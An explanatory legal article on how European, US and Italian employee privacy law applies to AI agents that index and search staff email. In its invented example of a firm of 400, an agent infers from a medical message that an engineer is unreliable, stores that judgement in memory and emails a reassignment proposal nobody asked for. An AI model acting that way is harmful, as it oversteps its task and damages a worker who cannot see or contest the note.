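# Employee privacy law and AI agents that read company email and chat

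## How agents read company mail, and the legal terms that apply

Employee privacy law limits what employers may find out about their workers and how they may do so. Much of it concerns corporate communications, meaning the email, chat, calendar entries and meeting transcripts on an employer's systems. Courts and legislatures developed most of these rules to cover managers who open mailboxes and software that logs traffic or searches for words.

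Employers now also connect AI agents to these systems. An agent is an AI system that uses a language model to plan steps, call tools and act towards a goal with little human direction. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, says such systems commonly have access to a company's internal data, such as email accounts, internal discussions, meetings and notes. An agent with that access can summarise a thread, work out who is holding up a task, or draft or send a reply.

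### From a mailbox to an answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is a useful example because Microsoft has published the steps Copilot follows. Other products differ in detail.

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. A search then looks for the texts whose vectors are closest to that of the question. Microsoft's documentation of its semantic index gives the example of a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. Unlike a keyword search, the index also matches related words such as "elated", "excited" and "amazed", so the user can find the message even if the colleague never wrote "praise". Microsoft switches the indexing on automatically, and administrators cannot turn it off, although they can keep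 particular shared file sites out of the company-wide index. Mail goes into a separate index for each user, which covers that user's own mailbox but not shared, delegated or archived ones.

When a user types a question, the software searches the index and returns only items that the user already has permission to open. The same check applies when a firm builds its own agents on the index through an interface called the Retrieval API, which, according to Microsoft, filters results by permission when the query runs. The check determines who may see a message regardless of their purpose, but much of data protection law depends on purpose. It also relies on permissions being set correctly. If someone once opened a confidential folder to the whole company, the software can return its contents to any employee.

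Next, the software adds the retrieved passages to the user's question and sends both to the language model. These passages are the only mailbox content available to the model. The software checks the model's answer against the company's data again before showing it to the user. Microsoft states that it does not use prompts, answers or retrieved data to train the underlying models.

A search assistant would stop after one round, but an agent may repeat the process many times. It splits the goal into subtasks, and for each one it can make a tool call, which is a request to another program, such as searching more mail, looking at a calendar, querying a customer database or sending a message. The result of one call affects the next. The AEPD points out that, without strict control over sources and tools, even a delayed response can lead the agent to take different steps for the same request.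 An employer without that control cannot predict which messages the agent will open.

Tool calls also send information out. Microsoft explained in 2024 that when Copilot uses a plugin to connect to an outside service, it writes a query for that service from the user's prompt, earlier interactions and data the user can access. The AEPD calls such requests "de facto partial outputs". Personal information can leave the company in one of these requests without appearing in the answer the user sees.

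Agent memory and activity logs remain after a task ends. Agent memory is what an agent keeps from one task and can reuse in later ones, whether facts about a person, a record of past work or revised instructions to itself. Activity logs record what the system did. Copilot's log holds the user's prompt, the answer and citations to its sources, and Microsoft gives administrators tools to search it. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, adds that the system copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's own mailbox, where compliance staff can search them, though nobody has yet shown that an employer disciplined a worker for what such a folder contained. Logs let an auditor reconstruct what an agent did with someone's mail, but they also create a new collection of personal information about the people who ask questions and the people they ask about.

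### How an agent differs from a manager or a filter

A manager who opens a colleague's mailbox reads at human speed and usually has a particular reason for looking. Most people's messages stay private because there are too many for a person to read. At a minute per message, one reader would need more than 13,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, to read 800,000 messages.

Older software can process a large volume of messages but extracts much less from them than a manager would by reading them. A traffic log records metadata, such as a message's sender, recipient, time and size, but not its content. A keyword filter processes content but only matches strings, such as a competitor's name or the word "confidential", so a person then has to read each flagged message and decide whether it matters. An agent can process as many messages as a filter and interpret them almost as well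 as a manager, and it may act on what it finds without anyone having read the messages.

Employers could access staff email long before AI agents existed. In *WFH*, Privacy International examined Office 365 with students from University College London and found features that can give employers access to all communications on Microsoft's services without employees' knowledge. Agents mainly reduce the effort of using that access, because an employer can ask an agent about the messages instead of reading them all.

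Searching by meaning can also lead an agent to personal information that its task did not require, which lawyers would call an incidental finding. Suppose an agent is looking for the causes of a delay, and a worker has told a colleague about a hospital appointment in a message that contains neither "late" nor "delay". A keyword filter set to those words would miss the message, but a semantic search could well rank it highly because the appointment might explain the delay. Employers who use semantic search should expect such findings routinely.

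### Three deployments

The legal questions depend heavily on whom the agent works for and what its instructions are.

*An assistant for one mailbox owner* can access only what the owner can, so nobody else in the company learns anything new, at least until someone opens the logs. The arrangement is worse for the owner's correspondents. Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, that people who communicate with an agent's user "are likely to have no knowledge" of the agent. The statement is mainly about technology companies that had planned to train AI models on private messages, several of which have now committed not to. But correspondents are just as unlikely to know about the agent when no training takes place.

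An agent that searches many mailboxes needs wider permissions than an ordinary employee has. An administrator would typically give it its own account with read access to other people's mail. Anyone allowed to question the agent can then indirectly see correspondence they could not open themselves. Their purpose may be innocent, such as finding out who last dealt with a supplier.

An agent told to look for misconduct, such as leaks, fraud or harassment, is a monitoring tool. Monitoring here means an employer's collection or examination of information about what workers do or say. The agent searches the mail of people nobody suspects to find the few who warrant suspicion. A worker can lose their job because of a mistaken match.

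An employer can easily move from one of these uses to another. If it already has company-wide search, it can look for misconduct by typing a different question, without installing new software that workers or their representatives might notice.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a firm of 400 people runs an agent that can search an index of 800,000 staff messages, about 2,000 per person. A manager asks it why a project is late. The agent retrieves 60 messages and uses five. One of the five shows that an engineer on the project is having medical treatment. The agent stores a note in its memory that the engineer is unreliable and emails a proposal to reassign the engineer's work.

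Several details matter for the law. Indexing covered every message in the firm, while retrieval passed roughly one in 13,000 to the model. Of those 60 messages, 55 contributed nothing to the answer. The manager asked about a project and received a judgement about a person. The agent found the treatment mentioned in a message but inferred the unreliability itself. The note remains after the task ends, so it could affect the answer to a later question from a different manager who has never heard of the treatment.

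### The terms of European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs all three deployments in the EU, and the UK has kept an amended version as the UK GDPR. It applies to **personal data**, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information need not be private, as the labour law scholar Frank Hendrickx stressed in a seminar discussion published as *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). In the invented case, the engineer's name in an email header and the agent's note are both personal data. Health data is one of several special categories that nobody may process unless a listed exception applies.

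"Processing" is an equally broad term. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, counts collection, storage, organisation and retrieval as processing in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Building and storing an index of staff mail is therefore processing, even if no one ever asks the agent a question.

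The **controller** is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, here usually the employer. A vendor that runs the agent on the employer's behalf is normally a **processor**, which must follow the employer's instructions. The employer is still responsible for complying with the law when it uses an agent to process the data.

Under the GDPR, all processing of personal data needs a **lawful basis**, of which there are six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Consent seldom works for employers because it must be freely given. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explains that workers usually can't give it freely because they depend on their employer and are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing the consequences. The EDPB accepts exceptions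 where refusing has no adverse effect, such as when a film crew works in an office and the employer finds equivalent desks elsewhere for staff who don't want to appear. An employer using an agent would presumably have to let staff keep their mail out of the index without any adverse effect, and it would still lack consent from the people who write to them. Birketts' *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data* notes that the UK regulator's guidance takes the same position on staff consent.

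So private employers often turn to legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this basis, which the board adopted in final form on 10 November, set three conditions, and an employer has to meet all of them:

1. The employer pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time.
2. It needs the data for that interest. The condition fails if the employer could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by means that intrude less.
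3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned do not override the employer's interest.

The last condition is the balancing test, which weighs the nature of the employer's interest against the effect on the people concerned and what they could reasonably expect. Extra safeguards can shift the result by reducing that effect. The employer should carry out and document the assessment before the processing begins. Reading content tends to count for more than it might seem. Commenting on the 2024 draft, the National Law Review highlighted the board's caution that even security tools may analyse message content and metadata extensively enough to affect the balance.

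It is less clear how strictly regulators will enforce these rules. The Belgian lawyer Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reads the final text as a softening, because it gives commercial interests more recognition and lets the benefits of processing count in the balancing test. He also finds it unclear how far an authority may replace a controller's reasonable assessment with its own. A proposed Article 88c of the GDPR would go further and recognise that controllers may develop and operate AI systems as a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards. Speakers in the discussion published by Wolters Kluwer asked whether employers could use this article to train AI on what their employees say.

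**Purpose limitation** forbids an employer to collect data for one stated purpose and reuse them for an incompatible one. Wery distinguishes a purpose from the interest behind it. For example, a company has an interest in promoting its products, and it processes customer data for the purpose of direct marketing. By analogy, a firm has an interest in finishing projects on time, and it might search mail for the purpose of finding the cause of a delay. The AEPD states that "the use of an AI agent is not a purpose in itself", so an employer must also say what the agent is for. Whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one depends on how closely the two are linked, the setting in which the employer collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. Staff write most email to get a piece of work done, so there is much room to argue about what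 else an employer may do with it.

**Data minimisation** allows an employer to process only the data necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an employer that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. The law firm Garrigues (2026) reports a case about health data, in which a prison in Lanzarote asked an official for a medical diagnosis to check on absence. A Spanish court found that this breached the principle, since the medical certificates the prison already held were enough.

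Minimisation overlaps with **proportionality**, the requirement that an intrusion be suited to a legitimate aim, no greater than needed, and fair on balance. The European Court of Human Rights applies this test to the reading of staff messages, using six factors it set out in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Hendrickx regards minimisation as more proactive, since a proportionality test can widen into a general judgement of what is reasonable. For an agent, minimisation raises questions about which messages should enter the index, how many passages should reach the model, and what should stay in memory afterwards.

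**Notice** is the information workers receive, before monitoring starts, about its existence, nature and extent. According to the AEPD, an employer that introduces an agent must also tell people about any additional recipients of their data, any change in how long it keeps the data, and any new purpose before it starts using the data for that purpose. The GDPR makes an exception when data come from a source other than the person they describe and informing each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB discusses this exception for web scraping. An employer might try the same argument for the thousands of outside correspondents in its mail archive, but it could hardly do so for its own staff, whom it can inform with a single email.

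A **data protection impact assessment (DPIA)** is a written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. The controller describes the planned operations, assesses whether they are necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead. EU regulators treat systematic monitoring, sensitive data, new technology and vulnerable people (including employees) as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require a DPIA. An agent's operations are hard to describe in advance because it chooses some of them while it runs, but an employer can still describe the limits it has set, such as which mailboxes the agent may search, which tools it may call and how long its notes are kept.

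### Why US law starts elsewhere

The United States has no general federal statute on personal data at work. Its federal law on staff messages grew out of rules against wiretapping and breaking into stored communications, so the first question is whether someone intercepted or opened a message without authority. An employer often has that authority if it owns the mail system or if its staff accepted a monitoring policy when they joined. When a worker sues over an intrusion, courts look for a reasonable expectation of privacy, and such a policy can defeat that claim too. A worker's signature on the policy can therefore settle much of an American case, although a European regulator would probably not accept it as freely given consent. Some states have added their own duties, and California has gone furthest towards European-style data rights for employees.

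## Bărbulescu v. Romania: the European test for reading an employee's messages

European judges apply six factors in cases about employers reading staff messages. The factors come from a case that Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer who lost his job over private chats, brought to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court hears cases against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, family life, the home and correspondence.

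### The chats and the dismissal

Bărbulescu joined the Bucharest office of a private company in 2004. The company asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. He already had a personal account. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the company's rules banned personal use of its computers and telephones, and he signed a copy of them in December 2006. The rules did not mention monitoring.

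On 3 July 2007 the company circulated a notice telling staff not to deal with private matters during working hours. The company had just dismissed a colleague, partly for private use of the internet, the telephone and the photocopier, and the notice warned that misconduct would be "carefully monitored and punished". Bărbulescu signed the notice between 3 and 13 July, but nobody established on which day. From 5 to 13 July the company recorded his messages in real time.

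At 4.30 p.m. on 13 July the company summoned him, produced charts showing that he used the internet more than his colleagues, and asked why he was using its resources for personal purposes. He replied in writing that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later the company confronted him with a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. Five of the messages came from his personal account. He answered that the company had committed a crime by breaching the secrecy of correspondence. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

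The Bucharest County Court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that once Bărbulescu had claimed his chats were about work, reading them was the only way to check. The Court of Appeal agreed. That reasoning may explain why the company read the messages, but it doesn't explain why the company had been recording them for more than a week before he made the claim.

### Two rulings in Strasbourg

In January 2016, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8, by six votes to one. It gave weight to the finding that the employer had opened the messages only after Bărbulescu said they were about work. It also noted that the employer had monitored only Messenger and that the Romanian courts had not relied on the messages' content.

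The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that can rehear important cases, reversed that result in September 2017 by 11 votes to 6. The Convention binds states, not companies, so the judges could not rule against the company, but they found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu from it. Those courts had never established whether the company warned him in advance that it might monitor his messages, what specific reason it had for monitoring them, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, or when it first opened the messages.

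The employer's ban on private use did not defeat Bărbulescu's claim. The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the ban had removed any reasonable expectation of privacy, because in its view "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". A firm therefore can't avoid the test by forbidding private email before it connects an AI agent. The Court awarded Bărbulescu €1,365 for his costs but no damages, because the majority thought the finding of a violation was enough.

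Six judges dissented in the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Raimondi, Dedov, Kjølbro, Mits, Mourou-Vikström and Eicke* (Raimondi, Dedov and colleagues, 2017). They broadly accepted the majority's general principles but thought it should have looked beyond the employment courts, where Bărbulescu had brought his case, to the other remedies in Romanian law. Romanian law made it a crime to breach the secrecy of correspondence. Its data protection law allowed complaints to a regulator and claims for compensation, and people could also sue under ordinary civil liability rules. Bărbulescu had not appealed when prosecutors closed his criminal complaint. The dissenters saw no reason to find a violation without evidence that these other remedies were inadequate.

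The majority and the dissenters also disagreed about whether Bărbulescu had been adequately warned. The Romanian courts had seen the signed notice and considered it sufficient, and the dissenters saw no reason to depart from that finding. The majority's view seems stronger, because even if Bărbulescu signed the notice before 5 July, it did not tell him that the company might read the content of his messages.

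In weighing the employer's interests against the employee's, the dissenters stressed that the monitoring was short, that it covered only electronic communications and internet activity, and that only the people involved in the disciplinary case saw the results. An employer whose agent searches everyone's mail all year could not claim such limits, so even the dissent offers it little help.

### The six factors and the firm of 400

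Paragraph 121 of the judgment lists the factors, and the Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, repeats them. The court did not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold for passing the test. It does not appear to have applied them to an AI agent yet, but they can be applied to the hypothetical firm of 400, whose agent used five of 800,000 indexed messages to explain a late project and judged an engineer unreliable.

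**Notice.** Employers should tell employees in advance that their messages may be monitored, and should normally explain clearly what kind of monitoring it is. Bărbulescu knew that private chat was forbidden, but that didn't mean he knew someone might read his messages. A handbook line about "using AI to support productivity" would fail for the same reason. Staff would need to know that the agent searches the content of everyone's mail, that managers can query it, and that it stores notes about people.

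The judges held that a warning counts only if it comes before monitoring starts. The firm's software processed every message when it built the index, perhaps months before any manager typed a question. If indexing is part of the monitoring, the firm must tell staff about it before building the index.

**Extent and intrusion.** This factor is the hardest to apply to an agent. The judges distinguished the flow of communications, such as who wrote to whom and when, from their content. They also considered whether an employer monitors all communications or only some, whether it limits the monitoring in time and space, and how many people can access the results. Bărbulescu's employer recorded one man's messages for nine days, while the firm of 400 indexes the content of everyone's email for as long as the index exists.

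The firm could argue that the extent was 60 messages rather than 800,000, because only 60 reached the language model. It could even argue for five, because only five affected the answer. Five is the least convincing figure because the agent had to process all 60 messages to identify those five, just as a manager might have to read 60 letters to find five useful ones.

Sixty fairly measures how much content the agent interpreted for this question. But the agent found those 60 by comparing the question with the whole index, and the judges asked whether monitoring covers everything or only a part. When they described what the Romanian courts had overlooked, they mentioned that the employer had recorded all of Bărbulescu's messages, as well as opened and printed them. That suggests using 800,000 to measure the breadth of the monitoring and 60 to measure its depth, while the five matter mainly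 when assessing the consequences.

The 800,000 indexed messages could reasonably be given less weight, because the firm's mail server already held them all and nobody learns anything from an index entry until someone asks a question. But the index lets someone ask about any of the 400 employees in a few seconds, so its breadth should still carry some weight, especially if the firm could have built a smaller one.

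Counting the people with access made sense in 2007, when each additional reader was another person who knew about Bărbulescu's private life. In the firm of 400, nobody opened a message to produce the answer. Counting only human readers gives zero until the answer appears and one afterwards, which poorly describes a search through 400 people's mail.

The judgment helps a little here, because it refers to people with access to the *results* of the monitoring. The manager has the answer, and compliance staff can find it in the logs. Whoever received the emailed proposal has part of it, and any manager whose later question retrieves the stored note will see part of it too. If the firm lets 30 managers question the agent, a sensible count would be those 30 plus the administrators, since each of them could get the information about the engineer without opening a message.

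**Legitimate reasons.** The Grand Chamber accepted that an employer has a legitimate interest in the smooth running of the company and may check that staff do their work. But it required a specific aim, and a weightier one for reading messages than for monitoring message traffic. The County Court had mentioned damage to IT systems, liability for illegal activity online and the loss of trade secrets. The Grand Chamber dismissed these risks as theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to them.

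A late project gives the firm a concrete reason to examine correspondence about that project. It is much harder to see how the delay justifies indexing the mail of the payroll clerk or the company nurse. If the firm says it indexed everything because the information might be useful one day, it is relying on the kind of theoretical reason that the Strasbourg court did not accept.

**Less intrusive means.** The test here is whether the employer could have achieved its aim without directly accessing the full contents of the messages. The manager could have asked the project's members what was delaying them. The firm could also have limited the search to the project's channel, or started with the dates when tasks stalled.

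An agent can be the less intrusive method. If the firm configures it to report only that one person's absence delayed the testing, without a name or a medical reason, the manager learns less than someone who had read the five messages. This can count in the firm's favour only if the firm actually sets up the agent this way, which it did not do in the example.

National rules on private messages are difficult to follow with such a system. According to the judgment's survey of national laws, employers in Germany and Portugal must stop reading once they have established that a message is private. A language model can't stop partway through as a person can, because it receives the whole retrieved passage at once, so any check for private content has to come before retrieval. The French government told the court that French law presumes messages on an employer's equipment to be professional unless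 the employee clearly marks them as personal, but few people would think to mark a note to a colleague that mentions a hospital appointment.

**Consequences.** Bărbulescu was dismissed, the most severe sanction available, and the Romanian courts had not considered how serious that was. The judges also considered it relevant whether an employer uses the results for its declared aim. The engineer has not lost their job so far, and the manager may reject the proposed reassignment. But the manager's declared interest was in a late project, and the agent wrote a lasting judgement about the engineer. That note could do more damage over several years than the reassignment would now, because the engineer can't dispute it if nobody has disclosed it.

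Safeguards should in particular prevent the employer from reading the content of messages unless it has told the employee beforehand that it might. An agent with permanent access to every mailbox has no such barrier by default. The firm would have to add one, for example by restricting which mailboxes the agent can search to answer a question about a project, and by deleting its notes about individuals when the task ends.

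The judges added that a monitored employee must be able to go to a court that can examine how the employer met these criteria. An agent's activity log could help with that examination. The Romanian courts never found out when the company first opened Bărbulescu's messages, but a good log would record to the second when the agent retrieved the message about the engineer's treatment.

The European Court of Human Rights explained in its questions and answers on the judgment, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), that employers may still monitor communications and dismiss people for private internet use if there are adequate safeguards. The firm of 400 could probably defend a search of the project's correspondence after proper notice, but notice alone would be a weak defence for searching all 800,000 messages.

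### Hidden cameras and phone bills

An employer that suspects theft will not want to warn the thief, a problem the Grand Chamber dealt with in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket had found large and growing gaps between its stock and its sales. It installed visible cameras and told staff about them, but it also hid cameras aimed at the tills. After ten days of filming, it dismissed several workers for theft. The judges found no violation of Article 8, by 14 votes to 3.

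In *López Ribalda v. Spain*, the European Court of Human Rights applied the *Bărbulescu* factors to a supermarket's covert filming of its staff. The court treated notice as one factor among several, but held that only an overriding need to protect significant public or private interests could excuse its absence. A slight suspicion of theft would not have been enough, but the supermarket had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, substantial losses, and grounds to think that several employees were acting together. It also filmed an area open to the public, where staff could expect less privacy.

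The supermarket already had its suspicion when it installed the hidden cameras. An employer that secretly runs an agent over everyone's mail to look for misconduct has no such suspicion to rely on, and it can't supply one later by pointing to what the agent found. The exception would fit better if the employer already had evidence of a leak and searched a few relevant mailboxes for ten days. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because the Council of Europe lists the ruling as a video surveillance case, and private correspondence is more sensitive than conduct at a shop till.

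The European Court of Human Rights returned to workplace communications in *Case of Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), which became final in February 2026. Petro Guyvan used one mobile phone for work and private calls. His employer paid for it up to a monthly limit and was entitled to call records to decide who owed what. In 2015 the employer noticed that his phone had been roaming abroad on days when the attendance register listed him as at work. It obtained 13 months of records from the operator, showing the time, duration, country and other party's number for each communication, and later dismissed him for absence.

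Ukrainian courts at three levels held that the records were not Guyvan's personal data. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. The company was entitled to use the records to divide up the bill, but it had used them for the "very different and unrelated purpose" of finding out where he was. It had also collected the numbers he was in contact with, though it did not need them to check whether he was at work. The court found a violation because the national courts had never properly applied the *Bărbulescu* criteria, but it did not rule out that reusing the records could be justified.

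*Guyvan* makes it harder for an employer to argue that buying an agent as a search tool means it isn't monitoring anyone. Guyvan's employer had obtained access to call records for accounting, and the criteria became relevant when it used them to check on him. In the firm of 400, the same would happen when an index meant for finding documents produces an assessment of an engineer's reliability. The records in *Guyvan* also contained no message content, so an agent limited to metadata would not escape scrutiny either.

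### Does a machine intrude by reading?

In all of these cases, people looked at what other people had said or done. An employer could argue that an agent is different because software has no awareness of, or interest in, the content of the messages it processes.

Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, put this argument in its best-known form after the press revealed that the National Security Agency had monitored Americans outside the surveillance statute. Posner (2005), in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that computers sift the data first, which keeps most private messages from reaching an intelligence officer. In a later passage, which Young (2006) quotes, he wrote that legal limits begin to apply when an officer wants to scrutinise a conversation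 that the program has picked out.

The argument works well for a spam filter. It also has some force in the firm of 400, where a manager reading the mailboxes would have come across many more secrets than the agent passed on. But Posner had in mind programs that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers and gave the matching messages to a person. An agent can give the manager a conclusion instead. The manager may never open any of the five messages, so the human scrutiny that Posner's limit depends on might never happen, but the engineer could still lose work because of a medical appointment.

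A defender of Posner could say that privacy is invaded only once the manager learns the agent's conclusion. That would cover the answer in the example, but not an agent that reassigned the work on its own without telling anyone why.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar argument in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a Grand Chamber case about the bulk interception of communications by British intelligence. The UK government accepted that it had interfered with the applicants' rights, but argued that any meaningful interference could have occurred only when communications were selected for examination. The Court disagreed, describing bulk interception as a gradual process with four stages. It said that Article 8 applies at each stage and that the interference increases as the process continues. The stages correspond fairly closely to what the agent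 did.

| Stage of bulk interception | Nearest equivalent in the firm of 400 | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Interception and initial storage | Indexing staff email | 800,000 |
| Mostly automated searching | Finding passages related to the manager's question | 60 selected from 800,000 |
| Examination by an analyst | Interpretation by the language model | 60 |
| Keeping, using and sharing the final product | The answer, the stored note and the emailed proposal | 5 used |

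This approach doesn't require a single number for the extent of the monitoring. Indexing 800,000 messages is a mild interference, and what the firm does with the five is a more serious one. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not particularly significant. But it also held that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference, even if the data are in a code that only a computer can make intelligible. The vector index that the firm keeps fits that description rather well.

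The third row of the table is the least certain. The judges had human analysts in mind and did not decide whether a language model can take an analyst's place. They said the need for safeguards is highest where "information about a particular person will be analysed" or where an analyst examines the content of messages. The first condition doesn't mention a human analyst, so the agent's assessment of the engineer seems to meet it, although a court could reasonably read the whole passage as being about analysis by people.

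Some organisations that intervened in the case pointed to harms that can occur even if no person reads the messages. The Open Society Justice Initiative argued that bulk interception could chill free expression. Staff who know that an AI agent processes every message might likewise stop telling colleagues about an illness or complaining about a manager, even if they trust that no person will read what they write.

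The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled on automated analysis in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned the French state's power to make telecoms providers run automated checks on all their users' traffic and location data to detect terrorist threats. The judges treated this as a serious interference in itself. They allowed it only while a state faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and only with effective review by a court or an independent body. Because automated analysis makes mistakes, a person must also re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against an individual.

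The ruling dealt with metadata, but a legal assessment by the German Bundestag (2021) considered applying its reasoning to the automated analysis of communications data. If that reasoning applied, states could use such analysis only when national security is under threat, and not as a permanent method of detecting crimes such as the distribution of child sexual abuse material.

Posner's argument therefore has little chance of succeeding as a complete defence in Europe. The GDPR leaves even less room for it, since its definition of processing covers automated operations. The argument is more useful for assessing how serious an intrusion is. Other things being equal, processing a message only with software probably intrudes less on privacy than having a manager read it.

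### From intelligence agencies to employers

Rulings on state surveillance don't bind a private employer directly. In a case like *Bărbulescu*, the European Court of Human Rights examines whether the state has protected the worker, and it gives states a wide margin of discretion in how they do so. *Big Brother Watch* also requires independent authorisation before bulk interception begins, whereas *Bărbulescu* requires nothing similar before a company monitors its email. The national security condition in *La Quadrature du Net* would make no sense in an office because it would rule out ordinary spam filters.

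Still, the two lines of cases are connected. When the European Court of Human Rights required "adequate and sufficient safeguards against abuse" of workplace monitoring, it cited two of its judgments on secret state surveillance, *Klass* and *Roman Zakharov*. It also held that similar principles apply whether a state interferes with someone's privacy itself or fails to protect that person from a private company. National courts would have good grounds for borrowing the idea that intrusion grows by stages and the requirement to assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. The rule that a person must check a machine's result before anyone acts on it would also suit a workplace, where a false match can get someone fired.

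In one respect employers are in a weaker position than intelligence agencies, because they can usually tell their staff what the agent does. The agencies legitimately need secrecy, which is partly why *Big Brother Watch* relies so heavily on independent supervision. Cases about state surveillance apply even more directly to public employers. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), listed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace*, a statutory college had monitored an employee's telephone, email and internet use. The court found a violation because no domestic law regulated such monitoring at the time.

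The latest ruling on business email also concerns a public authority, Portugal's competition authority, which had seized emails between employees and managers of companies under investigation with authorisation from a public prosecutor but not from a judge. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in July that work emails are protected communications even when they are purely about business, according to its *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026). Covington's *CJEU clarifies the conditions for seizure of business emails during competition inspections* (Inside Privacy, 2026) adds that an employer's ban on private use doesn't remove that protection, which matches the position in *Bărbulescu*.

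The seizures could be lawful without a judge's prior approval, as long as the law strictly limited them and a court could fully review them afterwards. One reason was that the authority did not have "unlimited or generalised access" to the emails and could use them only to identify the anticompetitive conduct it was investigating. An agent that can search every mailbox to answer any question a manager thinks of is limited in neither access nor purpose. It would be strange if a company could search its staff's mail more freely than a public authority investigating a cartel, although the judges were not asked about employers, and an employer could reply that it runs the mail system and isn't conducting a raid.

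The Court of Justice of the European Union was stricter about phones and computers that people use for both work and private life. Access to these devices can be a particularly serious interference because the data may allow very precise conclusions about someone's private life. In such cases, a court or an independent body must review the access beforehand. Many employees now read company mail on their own phones. Judges are likely to demand a much stronger justification from an employer whose agent can search such devices as well as the mail server.

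## Italy's rules on email logs and backups

Under the *Bărbulescu* factors, a court weighs an employer's monitoring after it has happened. Italian law also generally requires an employer to get a union's agreement or a labour inspector's permission before switching on a tool that could monitor staff remotely. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied this rule to email logs and mailbox backups, and much of its reasoning also applies to an agent's index.

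### Articles 4 and 8 of the Workers' Statute

The rule comes from Article 4 of the Workers' Statute, Law 300 of 1970, which a decree amended in 2015. It has three paragraphs:

1. An employer may use tools that also make it possible to monitor workers' activity remotely, but only for organisational or production needs, safety at work, or the protection of company assets. It must first reach a collective agreement with union representatives or, failing that, get authorisation from the labour inspectorate.
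2. Tools that workers use to do their jobs are exempt, as are systems that record entry and attendance.
3. An employer may use the resulting information to manage the employment relationship, but only if it collected the information lawfully, told workers how the tools and the checks work, and complied with data protection law.

Under the third paragraph, notice cannot make an unlawful collection lawful. An Italian employer that skipped the union agreement could not rely on a signed policy, even one that might decide an American case. The first paragraph resembles the co-determination rights of works councils elsewhere, except that the employer can turn to the inspectorate if talks fail.

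Article 8 forbids employers to inquire, even through third parties, into a worker's political, religious or union opinions, or into facts irrelevant to assessing the worker's professional aptitude.

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific data protection rules for employment. Italy's Privacy Code makes compliance with Articles 4 and 8 of the Workers' Statute a condition of lawful processing, so a breach of either can lead to a GDPR fine and possibly criminal liability.

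### Twenty-one days for email metadata

Mail servers automatically record metadata for each message, sometimes including the subject line. The Garante found during inspections that cloud email services may collect these records by default and keep them for a long time, sometimes without letting the employer shorten the retention period.

Italy's data protection authority responded with guidance in December 2023. As Provera reported in *Limitazioni alla conservazione delle email aziendali* (2024), the guidance normally allowed employers to keep email metadata for a few hours or days, and for no more than seven days unless they could show a need for longer. Employers could exceed the limit by following the procedure in Article 4(1) of the Workers' Statute, according to *Operational indications for the management of metadata of employees' e-mail accounts* (2024), a note from Confindustria, Italy's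 main employers' federation.

After receiving requests for clarification, the Garante suspended the guidance in February 2024 and opened a consultation on whether the retention limit was adequate. It asked in particular which uses of metadata would require longer retention (Garante Privacy, 2024). The replacement, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 6 giugno 2024* (2024), sets an indicative period of 21 days but doesn't explain the choice of that figure.

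An employer can keep email metadata for roughly 21 days under the exemption for work tools, on the ground that the mail system needs them to function. This period is not a deadline for deletion. The employer can keep the metadata longer if it proves that its technical or organisational circumstances require it. Otherwise it needs a union agreement or an authorisation, and even then the period must be proportionate to the purpose.

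The guidance covers only the records in server logs. It excludes the text of messages and the technical headers inside them, because these stay in the worker's mailbox and under the worker's control.

### Lombardy's logs

The Garante applied these ideas to the regional government of Lombardy, which it had inspected on its own initiative. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), the region kept email metadata for 90 days so that technicians could help when a message failed to arrive. The region used Microsoft 365 and said that Microsoft had set this period and that the region's administrators could not shorten it. It also kept logs of the websites staff visited, and of the blocked sites they tried to visit, for 12 months.

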